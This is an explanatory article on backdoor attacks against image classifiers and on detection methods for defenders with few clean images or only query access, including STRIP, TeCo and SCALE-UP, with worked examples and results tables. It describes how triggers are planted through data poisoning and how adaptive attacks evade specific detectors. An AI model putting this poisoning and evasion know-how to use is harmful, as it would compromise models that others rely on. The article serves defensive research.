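# Backdoor defence with few clean examples or only query access

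## Backdoor attacks and what the defender has to work with

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or change that an attacker chose in advance. The model works as its users expect on ordinary inputs, but gives the answer the attacker wanted when the trigger is present. Most backdoor research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The attacker usually wants the classifier to return one particular label, called the target label.

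The threat exists because few organisations train their own models from scratch. Most gather training data from strangers, pay an outside firm to do the training, download a finished network, or send their pictures to an online prediction service. In each case someone else could have planted a backdoor, and the user often has only a few trustworthy images to check the model with, or can only send queries and read the answers.

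### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

The standard backdoor attack comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They worked first with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images and added a trigger, either a bright pixel or a small bright pattern, to the bottom right corner of each copy. They gave the copies the labels an attacker would want, added them to the training set, and trained an ordinary network on the mixture. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On inputs without the trigger, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean data. On inputs with the trigger, the network failed to output the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

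A second experiment used traffic signs and a trigger the size of a Post-it note. The network classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow note stuck to it. A buyer who tests such a network on held-out images won't detect the backdoor, because none of those images contains the trigger.

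Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, write the training objective as the sum of a loss on clean data and a loss on poisoned data:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N_b}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{N_p}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'_j;\theta),\,y_t\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets further from the label. The first sum runs over the $N_b$ clean images $x_i$ with their true labels $y_i$. The second runs over the $N_p$ poisoned images $x'_j$, all with the target label $y_t$. For a patch, $x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$, where $t$ is the trigger pattern, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Whoever runs the training sees one dataset and minimises one ordinary loss, and only the attacker knows that the data has a clean part and a poisoned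 part.

A large network can satisfy both parts at once. In the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. Repairs that search for the neurons responsible for the backdoor rely on some separation of this kind.

The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that contains the attacker's trigger, can be very small. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) needed only about 50 doctored photographs, against some 600,000 clean ones, to make a face recogniser mistake people wearing a certain pair of glasses for a chosen person more than nine times in ten. Attackers can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the data. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes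 attackers who edit a published model's weights directly, and others who flip single bits in the memory of the machine that runs it.

### The attacks that recur in tests of defences

Eight other attacks often appear alongside BadNets. Blend, also from Chen and colleagues, faintly mixes a second picture $k$, such as a cartoon, into the whole image, giving $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$ with a small $\alpha$. The label-consistent attack, from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019), poisons only images that already belong to the target class. It first distorts them slightly so that their content is hard to classify and the network relies on the trigger instead. The physical attack in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) allows the trigger's position and appearance to change between training and use, as when a sticker is photographed from a new angle. TUAP,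 from *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020), uses a targeted universal adversarial perturbation as its trigger, which is a single noise pattern computed to push any input towards the target class.

The remaining four attacks have triggers with no fixed patch. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the whole image along one fixed, smooth and barely visible warp. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents ISSBA, in which an encoder network hides a short string in each image as faint noise that differs from image to image. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trains a generator alongside the classifier to draw a pattern for each image that should work only on that image. *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a counterclockwise rotation of 16 degrees or a shift of 6 pixels to the right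 as the trigger.

These designs are meant to evade particular kinds of inspection. Someone looking through a BadNets training set can spot images with plainly wrong labels, so the label-consistent attack uses labels that match the images. This attack needs the distortion to work well. When Turner and colleagues only stamped the trigger on correctly labelled images, the attack exceeded a 50% success rate for just one class, even with 25% poisoning. WaNet is designed to be hard for people to notice. Forty people who had been briefed on the attack misjudged 28% of a mixed set of clean and warped traffic signs, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier attacks.

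In most tests, the attack sends every triggered input to a single target label, which is called all-to-one. In an all-to-all attack, the wrong label depends on the true class. For example, digit $i$ is classified as $i+1$. This is somewhat harder for the attacker. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, WaNet succeeded on 99.55% of triggered inputs in the all-to-one form and 93.36% in the all-to-all form.

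### Why a search for one fixed patch fails

Early defences were designed for triggers like the BadNets corner patch. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, computes for each label the smallest patch that would make the model assign that label to any clean image. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, the method flags the model as backdoored, usually with an anomaly index of 2 as the cut-off.

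The search can succeed only if a single small patch triggers the backdoor in every image. A warp shifts pixels across the whole picture, and the resulting change depends on the original content, so no small patch can reproduce it. When the trigger varies by image, the search has no common pattern to find. Nguyen and Tran tested this with a control in their input-aware work. When they left out the part of training that stops one image's trigger from working on another, Neural Cleanse flagged the network with an index of 9.43. It did not flag the network when that part was included.

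A trigger that covers the whole image can still be detected. In a control experiment in Nguyen and Tran's WaNet paper, a network given plain BadNets-style training on warped images learned incidental pixel artefacts of the warping, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor by finding a small scatter of points. The network evaded detection only after Nguyen and Tran added randomly warped images with correct labels to the training data, which forced it to learn the one chosen warp.

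Li and colleagues argue that other defences also assume the trigger is the same for all images. Pruning methods cut neurons that stay dormant on clean images, assuming that a few separate neurons encode the trigger. That is plausible for a simple fixed pattern but doubtful for one that changes with the image. Methods that locate the image region behind a decision work only if that region is compact and recurs across images. Retraining can also fail on unusual triggers. When Xu and colleagues applied neural attention distillation, a retraining method, to traffic-sign networks, the success rate of BadNets fell to 0.21%, while both versions of BATT stayed at 99.99%. These results come from the attacks' own designers, who also chose which defences to test.

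### Access and data

A firm that has downloaded a network from a public repository has white-box access, meaning it can read and change every weight. A customer of an online prediction service has black-box access and can only send inputs and read outputs. If the service returns a probability for each class, the customer can see how altering a picture changes the model's confidence. If it returns only the predicted class, the customer has label-only access and can see an alteration's effect only when that class changes.

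Separately, defenders differ in how much clean data they have. A company that outsourced its training but kept its own dataset may hold a few per cent of the training images or more; Nguyen and Tran tested one repair with 2,500 clean images, 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Guo and colleagues consider a defender with 100 clean images per class. That is 1,000 images for a ten-class task, which a customer could collect and label by hand, and 20,000 for a task with 200 classes, which would take much more work. A workshop that bought a classifier of machine faults might have one reference photograph of each fault, or one image per class. Someone who sends unlabelled images to a service as they arrive may have no clean examples at all.

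A defender with few clean examples may still have full access to the model, and one with only query access may have plenty of clean data. Shapley Pruning can work from one image per class, but it needs all the model's weights. A customer who can only query the model through a service therefore cannot prune it, however many clean images they have. SCALE-UP needs neither weights nor clean data, because it tests whether a prediction stays the same when the image is brightened.

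Even a defender with label-only access and no data has one simple option. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) and *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* both propose flipping or shrinking every picture before passing it to the model, because a backdoor tied to a fixed trigger may not activate once the trigger's position or appearance has changed. But such preprocessing can reduce accuracy on clean inputs without stopping the attack. When Nguyen and Tran lightly smoothed the pictures they sent to a network with an input-aware backdoor, accuracy on clean inputs fell from 94.65% to 69.30%, and 99.61% of triggered inputs still received the target label.

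### Flagging an input, judging a model, repairing it

Input-level detection checks each input for a trigger. Guo and colleagues compare it to a firewall. The user of a prediction service can refuse a suspicious image, but the backdoor stays in the model. A defender who has a suspect training set can use the same kind of detection score to discard poisoned images before training.

Model-level detection methods, such as Neural Cleanse, test whether a model contains a backdoor. They suit a firm that must accept or reject a network. The firm cannot learn from the verdict alone which past inputs carried the trigger.

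Repair changes the model's weights so that the trigger stops working while clean inputs keep their correct labels. This requires white-box access, but it can be done without first checking whether the model has a backdoor. Fine-Pruning, an early repair method, removes neurons that are dormant on clean images whether or not the model has a backdoor.

### How researchers measure success

If a classifier with ten classes correctly labels 940 of 1,000 clean test images, its clean accuracy is 94%. With 100 images per class, 900 are outside the target class. If the classifier gives 882 of these the target label when the trigger is added, the attack success rate (ASR) is 98%. A good repair lowers the ASR and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

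Turner and colleagues define ASR in this way, leaving out images that already belong to the target class. The formula in Abbasi and colleagues' survey averages over all test images, so even a network without a backdoor scores about 10% in the example. An ASR of 10% after a repair could therefore mean complete success under the survey's definition but a partly working backdoor under Turner and colleagues' definition. One paper may even mix the two definitions. Xu and colleagues report an ASR of 5.75% for a traffic-sign network that nobody attacked, well above the 0.21% they give for BadNets after repair.

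Detectors need other measures. Suppose one gives each input a score, higher meaning more suspicious, and the defender tries it on ten inputs:

| Input | Scores |
|---|---|
| Triggered | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 |
| Clean | 0.75, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 |

If the defender flags every input scoring above 0.35, the detector catches four of the five triggered inputs, a recall of 80%. It also flags two of the five clean ones, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 40%. Four of the six flagged inputs are triggered, so precision is 67%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73. Raising the threshold to 0.77 lowers the FPR to zero and recall to 60%, and F1 becomes 0.75.

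AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random triggered input scores above a random clean one, with ties counting half. The table contains 25 such pairs, and the triggered input has the higher score in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5. The same measures apply to model-level detection, with whole models in place of inputs.

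Precision and F1 also depend on how common triggers are. The table has as many triggered inputs as clean ones, but a deployed service would normally see far fewer triggered inputs. If one input in a thousand carries a trigger, a detector with an FPR of 5% raises about fifty false alarms for each triggered input, whatever its F1 on a balanced test set.

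## Detecting triggers by disturbing the input (STRIP and TeCo)

A customer who can only query a model can still send it altered copies of an image and compare the predictions. Damaging an ordinary image enough usually changes the prediction. If the image contains a trigger, the prediction often stays at the target label even when the rest of the image is damaged, because the model has learned to rely on the trigger. Several input-level detection methods look for this difference.

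In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured how strongly a trigger can override the rest of an image. They poisoned a traffic-sign classifier with 200 triggered images, 0.5% of the training set, all from a single class. The trigger still made the model assign the target label to more than half of the images across all classes. When they put the trigger on random images that belonged to none of the classes, the model returned the target label 98.7% of the time.

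### STRIP: overlaying clean images

STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", blends other pictures into the suspect image. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a handwritten-digit classifier whose backdoor turns every triggered digit into a 7. When they blended a clean 8 with other digits, the predictions varied. When they added the trigger, a small square in the corner, the model predicted 7 for every blend.

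The test has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ clean images at random and blend each one with the suspect image.
2. Send the $N$ blends to the model and collect the predicted probabilities.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction and take the average.
4. Flag the suspect image if the average is at or below a threshold.

Entropy measures how unsure a prediction is. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. If $p_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for blend $n$, and there are $M$ classes, the score of image $x$ is

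$$H(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}\right)$$

Suppose a model has two classes and the defender makes three blends of each suspect image:

| Suspect image | Probabilities for the three blends | Entropies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.90, 0.10), (0.50, 0.50), (0.20, 0.80) | 0.47, 1.00, 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Triggered | (0.99, 0.01), (0.98, 0.02), (0.97, 0.03) | 0.08, 0.14, 0.19 | 0.14 |

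With a threshold of 0.3, STRIP flags only the triggered image.

STRIP's score is the average entropy of the model's predictions across blends, so it doesn't directly measure whether the label changes from one blend to the next. If a model gave (0.99, 0.01) for one blend and (0.01, 0.99) for another, the label would flip but the average entropy would be only 0.08. STRIP works on clean images because blending two of them usually makes the model's prediction uncertain. Li and colleagues, who tested their ISSBA attack against STRIP, describe the score as the entropy of the average prediction. That version would give 1.00 for the same two blends, so entropies from different papers may not be comparable.

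To choose a threshold, the defender computes the score for a set of clean images, fits a normal distribution to the results, and picks the value below which an acceptable share of clean images falls, such as 1%. This requires the model's probabilities and some clean images, which don't need labels. According to the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), 100 clean images are enough for high precision. A defender with only ten could still make ten blends, but would have little data for estimating the threshold.

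### STRIP's original results

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a German collection of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each combination of trigger and dataset, with 100 blends per image. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with the square trigger and no triggered images in the other four cases. The paper's headline figure of under 1% missed is an average. On CIFAR-10 with a small trigger, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029, while the highest of any triggered image was below 10⁻⁸.

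In Gao and colleagues' own tests, STRIP perfectly separated clean images from images whose trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture covering the whole frame. The gap was narrow, with a highest triggered entropy of 0.0024 and a lowest clean entropy of 0.0035. This result is a counterexample to the survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), which states that STRIP works only on triggers that sit in a corner or overlap little with the main content. STRIP also worked when one model had ten different triggers.

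The test can be quick. On GTSRB, it needed only ten blends to separate all the clean images from the triggered ones, and it took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction.

Gao and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method. They blended each poisoned training image with ten clean ones, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training set. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time, and triggered images now had about the same entropy as clean ones. They argue that a defender would notice anyway, because the clean images all had entropies above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. The mean was 1.11 in their ordinary backdoored model with the same trigger. This check works only if the defender knows what entropies a model without this manipulation would produce.

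### Triggers that depend on the image

STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any image and survives the overlay. A source-specific backdoor breaks this assumption because its trigger works only on images from certain classes. Gao and colleagues trained a model with such a backdoor on CIFAR-10, using seven source classes. The trigger had an ASR of 98.20% on those classes but fooled the model on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed somewhat, but Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP is ineffective here because a defender who has never seen a triggered image can't tell where to set the threshold.

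Tang and colleagues introduced TaCT, an attack that is harder to detect and can use a single source class. The attacker adds the trigger to some images from other classes but keeps their correct labels, so the model learns to respond to the trigger only when it appears with content from the source class. Blending in another picture damages that content, so the trigger has less effect on the prediction and the entropy rises towards that of a clean image.

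An overlay from the source class might keep the trigger working, but random overlays rarely come from that class when there are many classes. Tang and colleagues therefore gave STRIP an advantage that a real defender wouldn't have by blending suspect images only with pictures from the source class. STRIP still had to flag 54.2% of clean traffic signs to catch 95% of triggered ones.

Image-specific triggers cause a similar failure. When Nguyen and Tran put input-aware triggers on images the triggers were not made for, the classifiers still correctly labelled 88.16% of CIFAR-10 images and 96.80% of traffic signs. A STRIP blend changes the image that the trigger was made for, so the trigger stops working and the entropies fall in the same range as those of clean images. Li and colleagues likewise found much higher entropies for ISSBA than for earlier attacks, on both ImageNet photographs and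 celebrity faces. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) conclude in *IBD-PSC* that adaptive attacks can easily get around STRIP's assumption.

### TeCo: comparing different kinds of damage

TeCo, short for "test-time corruption robustness consistency evaluation", needs only the predicted label. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) first tested models with five different backdoors on images damaged in 15 standard ways, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. The models' accuracy on clean images fell at a similar pace under most kinds of damage, but their ASR on triggered images fell little under some kinds and sharply under others.

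To test an image, TeCo first records the model's label for it before any corruption. It then applies one type of corruption at severities 1 to 5 and records the first severity at which the label changes, or 6 if it never changes. After repeating this for all 15 types of corruption, TeCo computes the standard deviation of the recorded severities and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold.

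With four corruptions, the results might look like this:

| Image | Noise | Blur | Fog | JPEG | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Triggered | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2.28 |

STRIP flags an image if the model's predictions are unusually stable, whereas TeCo flags it if they are stable under some corruptions and fragile under others. An image whose label never changed would receive a 6 for every corruption and a TeCo score of zero, the same as a perfectly consistent clean image. TeCo would therefore miss a trigger that survived all the corruptions, even though STRIP should catch this kind most easily. A trigger that failed at the first level of every corruption would also score zero.

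Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the unevenness arises because backdoor training teaches the model to rely on a simple, repetitive pattern. Some corruptions mainly damage texture and others mainly damage structure, so a simple pattern may survive one kind but not the other. A clean image contains more varied information, so different corruptions should affect it more evenly. Liu and colleagues leave a formal theory to future work.

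TeCo takes at most 75 queries plus one for the original image. It usually takes fewer, because it moves on to the next corruption as soon as the label changes. STRIP uses 100 queries in its standard form, or ten in the fast version. A defender can reduce the number of queries in TeCo by lowering the maximum severity. Using fewer kinds of corruption is riskier. With only the digital corruptions, such as pixelation and JPEG compression, the average AUROC was 0.536, barely above chance, compared with 0.945 for the full set.

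### TeCo's original results

Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on seven attacks, five datasets and four network architectures, with a poisoning rate of 10%. Two of the attacks are new here. LF uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern as its trigger, and LIRA learns a faint trigger that differs from image to image. The table gives the AUROC of both detectors on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, a common convolutional network:

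| Attack | STRIP | TeCo |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.790 | 0.911 |
| Blend | 0.726 | 0.935 |
| LF | 0.973 | 0.939 |
| Input-aware | 0.283 | 0.905 |
| WaNet | 0.395 | 0.915 |
| LIRA | 0.555 | 0.953 |
| ISSBA | 0.364 | 0.868 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that triggered images tended to have higher entropy than clean ones, whereas STRIP flags images with low entropy. Even on BadNets, STRIP did far worse than in Gao and colleagues' tests. TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.943 across all datasets and architectures, against about 0.69 for STRIP. A third detector, trained on clean images to spot traces of triggers in an image's frequency patterns, averaged about 0.85.

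There were exceptions. TeCo's AUROC for BadNets was only 0.682 on CIFAR-10 with MobileViT, a small network that combines convolutions with a transformer. STRIP reached 0.944 against the input-aware attack on a large transformer trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Liu and colleagues repeated that experiment with new random seeds and got similar results, so image-specific triggers don't defeat STRIP on every model. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2023) reports that TeCo fails on VGG networks.

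AUROC does not show how a defender with no clean data should choose a threshold. Liu and colleagues suggest a fixed threshold of 1 for TeCo. On test sets with roughly equal numbers of clean and triggered images, this gave an average accuracy of about 79%, ranging from 65% for convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet to 92% for those on GTSRB. When they instead used the score of a single clean image as the threshold, average accuracy rose to about 88%.

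False alarms remain a problem. With PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10, TeCo caught 97% of triggered images on average but also flagged 12% of clean ones. These figures use the thresholds that gave the best F1 for each attack, which a defender wouldn't know. If triggers are rare, most flagged images would be clean.

The method also assumes that the model has a backdoor. When Liu and colleagues applied thresholds from backdoored traffic-sign models to a clean one, TeCo flagged about 55% of the clean images. They suggest first running a model-level detector such as AEVA, which also needs only labels. TeCo is also weaker against all-to-all attacks. On GTSRB, its average AUROC fell from 0.940 under all-to-one attacks to 0.775 under all-to-all attacks, while STRIP's fell to 0.393.

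Liu and colleagues then tried to build backdoors that TeCo would miss. They added a term to the training loss that pushes the model to react to corruption the same way on clean and triggered images. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the strongest version cut TeCo's AUROC from 0.911 to 0.576, but it also reduced the model's clean accuracy to 51%, which a user would quickly notice. They conclude that evading TeCo weakens the attack.

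Their results for ISSBA on CIFAR-10 are less reassuring. With a small weight on the extra term, TeCo's AUROC fell to 0.591, while the ASR dropped only from 97.2% to 91.7% and clean accuracy from 92.7% to 89.8%. On GTSRB and CIFAR-100, the same attack left TeCo's AUROC at about 0.91.

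## Detecting triggers by scaling pixel values (SCALE-UP)

SCALE-UP checks an image for a trigger by multiplying its pixel values by several factors, sending the brightened copies to the model, and counting how many get the same label as the original. A clean image's label usually changes as the image gets brighter, whereas a triggered image tends to keep the target label. Guo and colleagues presented the method at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. Like TeCo, it needs only the predicted label, but it takes just five extra queries per image.

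Earlier work on physical triggers had suggested that raising a trigger's pixel values doesn't weaken a backdoor attack and may even strengthen it. A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can't brighten it alone, so Guo and colleagues studied the effect of brightening the whole image. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 with two backdoors, BadNets and ISSBA. The BadNets trigger was a 4-by-4 square of random pixel values, while ISSBA hides different faint noise in each image. Both attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time.

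SCALE-UP tracked the probability of the model's original label for each image as the pixel values rose. In the backdoored models, the average probability fell for clean images but stayed fairly level for triggered ones. In a model without a backdoor, it fell for both, which shows that the steadiness comes from the backdoor training and not from the patch of random pixels alone.

In their conference slides, Guo and colleagues suggest that the model responds more linearly to a trigger than to ordinary features. If a trigger adds to the target label's score in proportion to its pixel values, tripling those values triples its contribution. Ordinary objects have no such simple link between brightness and class, so making a photograph of a frog eleven times brighter doesn't make it look more like a frog.

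### How the test works

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), with one value each for red, green and blue. The test has five steps:

1. Send the image $x$ to the model and record its label, $C(x)$.
2. Make five copies, multiplying all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and set every result above 1 back to 1.
3. Send the five copies to the model.
4. Compute the share of copies that received the label $C(x)$.
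5. Flag the image if this share is above a threshold $T$.

Guo and colleagues call the share in step 4 the scaled prediction consistency (SPC):

$$SPC(x)=\frac{\sum_{n\in S}\mathbb{I}\{C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\}}{|S|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of factors, $|S|$ is the number of factors, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they don't.

Step 2 affects dark and bright pixels differently:

| Original value | Times 3 | Times 11 |
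|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 (clipped from 2.20) |
| 0.50 | 1.00 (clipped from 1.50) | 1.00 (clipped from 5.50) |

With a factor of 3, only the brightest pixel reaches the limit of 1, and the two darker pixels keep their relative brightness. With a factor of 11, every value above about 0.09 becomes 1. A brown pixel with the colour values (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) turns a brighter brown, (0.9, 0.6, 0.3), at a factor of 3 and white at a factor of 11. Large parts of an ordinary photograph lose their detail this way. Hou and colleagues and *TED++* (2025), which presents a later detector, both describe this clipping as a built-in limitation of the method.

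Suppose the target label is "truck" and the defender tests two pictures of frogs, one of them with a trigger:

| Image | Original | ×3 | ×5 | ×7 | ×9 | ×11 | SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | frog | frog | frog | bird | ship | ship | 0.4 |
| Triggered | truck | truck | truck | truck | truck | truck | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, SCALE-UP flags only the triggered image.

With five scaling factors, an image can only score 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Every threshold from 0.4 to just below 0.6 therefore leads to the same decisions, and the defender has only five settings to choose from besides flagging everything or nothing. If 4% of clean images keep their label in all five copies, every setting except flagging nothing has a false positive rate of at least 4%. More factors would give a finer scale, but each one requires another query.

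A defender without clean images also has no basis for setting the threshold. Guo and colleagues report their main results as AUROC, which doesn't help with that choice.

### Correcting for steady classes

When clean images are brightened, their predicted labels stay the same more often in some classes than in others. A single threshold for all classes would cause more false alarms in the classes whose labels change less. Guo and colleagues therefore designed a second version of the test for defenders who have clean images of every class. Their main experiments used 100 per class.

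The defender first computes the SPC of each clean image, then the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each class $i$. This takes six queries per image, or 6,000 for CIFAR-10 and 120,000 for a task with 200 classes, but the defender has to do it only once. When a new image arrives, the defender adjusts its SPC using the mean and deviation of the class that the model predicts for it, $\hat{y}$. Guo and colleagues print the adjustment as

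$$NSPC(x)= SPC(x)-\frac{\mu_{\hat{y}}}{\sigma_{\hat{y}}}$$

The usual way to standardise a score is different. It subtracts the mean first and then divides the result by the deviation:

$$\frac{SPC(x)-\mu_{\hat{y}}}{\sigma_{\hat{y}}}$$

The two formulas can rank images in opposite orders. Take two images that both have an SPC of 0.8:

| Predicted class | Mean | Deviation | Printed formula | Usual formula |
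|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2 | 0.6 / 0.1 = 6.0 |
| Frog | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7 | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 |

Clean ships in this example nearly always score between 0 and 0.4, so a score of 0.8 is very unusual for a ship, but clean frogs often score that high. The usual formula therefore makes the ship far more suspicious, while the printed formula makes the frog more suspicious.

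Guo and colleagues say they automatically bring the formula's two terms to the same level, but they don't give the rule for doing so. Their formula for the deviation also uses the image itself where only its SPC makes sense, so the missing brackets may be a similar mistake. The code and saved SPC scores they released are a better starting point for repeating the experiment than the printed formula.

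Both formulas are undefined when all the clean images of a class have the same SPC, because they divide by the deviation, which is then zero. This can easily happen if the defender has just a few images per class, since SPC has only six possible values.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why triggered images keep their label. They adapted it from AEVA, a detector that tests whole models. The argument replaces the neural network with a kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new image with every training image. Each training image votes for its own label, and its vote has more weight the closer it is to the new image. Research on very wide neural networks has linked their training to models of this kind. The weight here is

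$$K(x,x_i)=e^{-2\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert x-x_i\rVert$ is the distance between the two images, computed from their pixel values, and $\gamma$ is a positive number that sets how fast the weight falls with distance.

Let $B$ be the total weight of the clean training images, $B_t$ the part of it that belongs to the target class, and $P$ the total weight of the poisoned images. The probability of the target label is then

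$$\phi_t=\frac{B_t+P}{B+P}\ \ge\ \frac{P}{B+P}$$

If $P$ is larger than $B$, the target label gets more than half of the vote. By the theorem, this happens for a triggered image multiplied by any factor $n\ge 1$, as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones.

To prove it, Guo and colleagues take the two numbers as equal and pair each poisoned image with the clean image from which the attacker made it. The two images in a pair differ only inside the trigger patch. When a triggered test image arrives, multiplied by $n$, the area outside the patch is equally far from both, so the comparison depends on the pixels inside. Let a trigger pixel have the value $t$ and the clean pixel underneath it the value $x_i$. The brightened trigger pixel has the value $nt$. Its squared distance from the clean pixel minus its squared distance from the poisoned one is

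$$(nt-x_i)^2-\big((n-1)t\big)^2=\delta^2+2(n-1)\,\delta t,\qquad \delta=t-x_i$$

The first term on the right, $\delta^2$, is never negative. Guo and colleagues assume that $\delta t$ is close to zero on average, so the second term is negligible. The test image is then closer to the poisoned image in each pair, which makes $P$ larger than $B$.

The experiments do not come close to meeting the condition on numbers. Guo and colleagues poisoned 5–10% of the training data, leaving 9 to 19 clean images for every poisoned one. For $P$ to match $B$, the average poisoned image would need 9 to 19 times the weight of the average clean one. A kernel whose weight falls quickly with distance could produce this ratio, and the target label could also win with less than half of the vote if the clean images split theirs among several classes. The proof covers neither case. Guo and colleagues write that the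 conclusion also applies when the network overfits the poisoned images (learns them too closely), but the proof does not model overfitting.

The assumption about the average matters too, because $\delta t$ can be positive or negative. Here are two pixels with a factor of 3:

| Trigger pixel | Clean pixel | Trigger pixel after scaling and clipping | Squared distance to poisoned pixel | Squared distance to clean pixel |
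|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the trigger is brighter than what it covers, and the brightened pixel is closer to the poisoned image, as the theorem requires. In the second row, the trigger is darker, and brightening makes it match the clean image exactly. For a white trigger, $\delta t$ is never negative, so the assumption is wrong, but the error helps the argument. A dark grey trigger on bright pictures would weaken the argument. A fully black trigger avoids this problem because multiplying zero leaves it unchanged.

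The proof also uses pixel values as high as 11, which the model never receives because the defender clips them at 1. This gap is easier to close than the others. If a trigger pixel is brighter than the clean pixel it replaced, then once scaling has raised it to 1, it is closer to the poisoned value than to the clean one, whatever the scaling factor. The argument therefore still holds for bright patches after clipping.

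The theorem also assumes that the trigger replaces some pixels with a fixed pattern. WaNet warps the image and ISSBA computes new noise for each image, so neither fits, although SCALE-UP has its largest lead over other detectors on these two attacks. The theorem covers only triggered images, but a detector also needs the model's predictions for clean images to change when their pixel values are scaled. Guo and colleagues support this only with experiments.

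### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

Guo and colleagues tested six attacks: BadNets, the label-consistent attack, the physical attack, TUAP, WaNet and ISSBA. They trained the models with *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), an open-source toolbox of attacks and defences that now includes SCALE-UP. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel photographs. Each test set contained clean and triggered images, plus a copy of each with a little random noise added to keep the detectors from being tuned too closely to the originals.

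They compared SCALE-UP with four other detectors. STRIP, which overlays clean images, was the only one that needed probabilities. ShrinkPad shrinks the image and pads it back to its old size. DeepSweep applies a series of image transformations. It normally retrains the model as well, but Guo and colleagues left out that step because a customer with query access couldn't carry it out. The fourth is the detector trained to spot traces of triggers in an image's frequency patterns, which Liu and colleagues also compared with TeCo. The table shows the AUROC of each method on CIFAR-10:

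| Attack | STRIP | ShrinkPad | DeepSweep | Frequency | SCALE-UP, no clean images | SCALE-UP, 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.989 | 0.951 | 0.967 | 0.891 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Label-consistent | 0.941 | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.889 | 0.947 | 0.954 |
| Physical | 0.971 | 0.631 | 0.946 | 0.881 | 0.969 | 0.970 |
| TUAP | 0.671 | 0.869 | 0.743 | 0.851 | 0.816 | 0.830 |
| WaNet | 0.475 | 0.531 | 0.506 | 0.461 | 0.918 | 0.925 |
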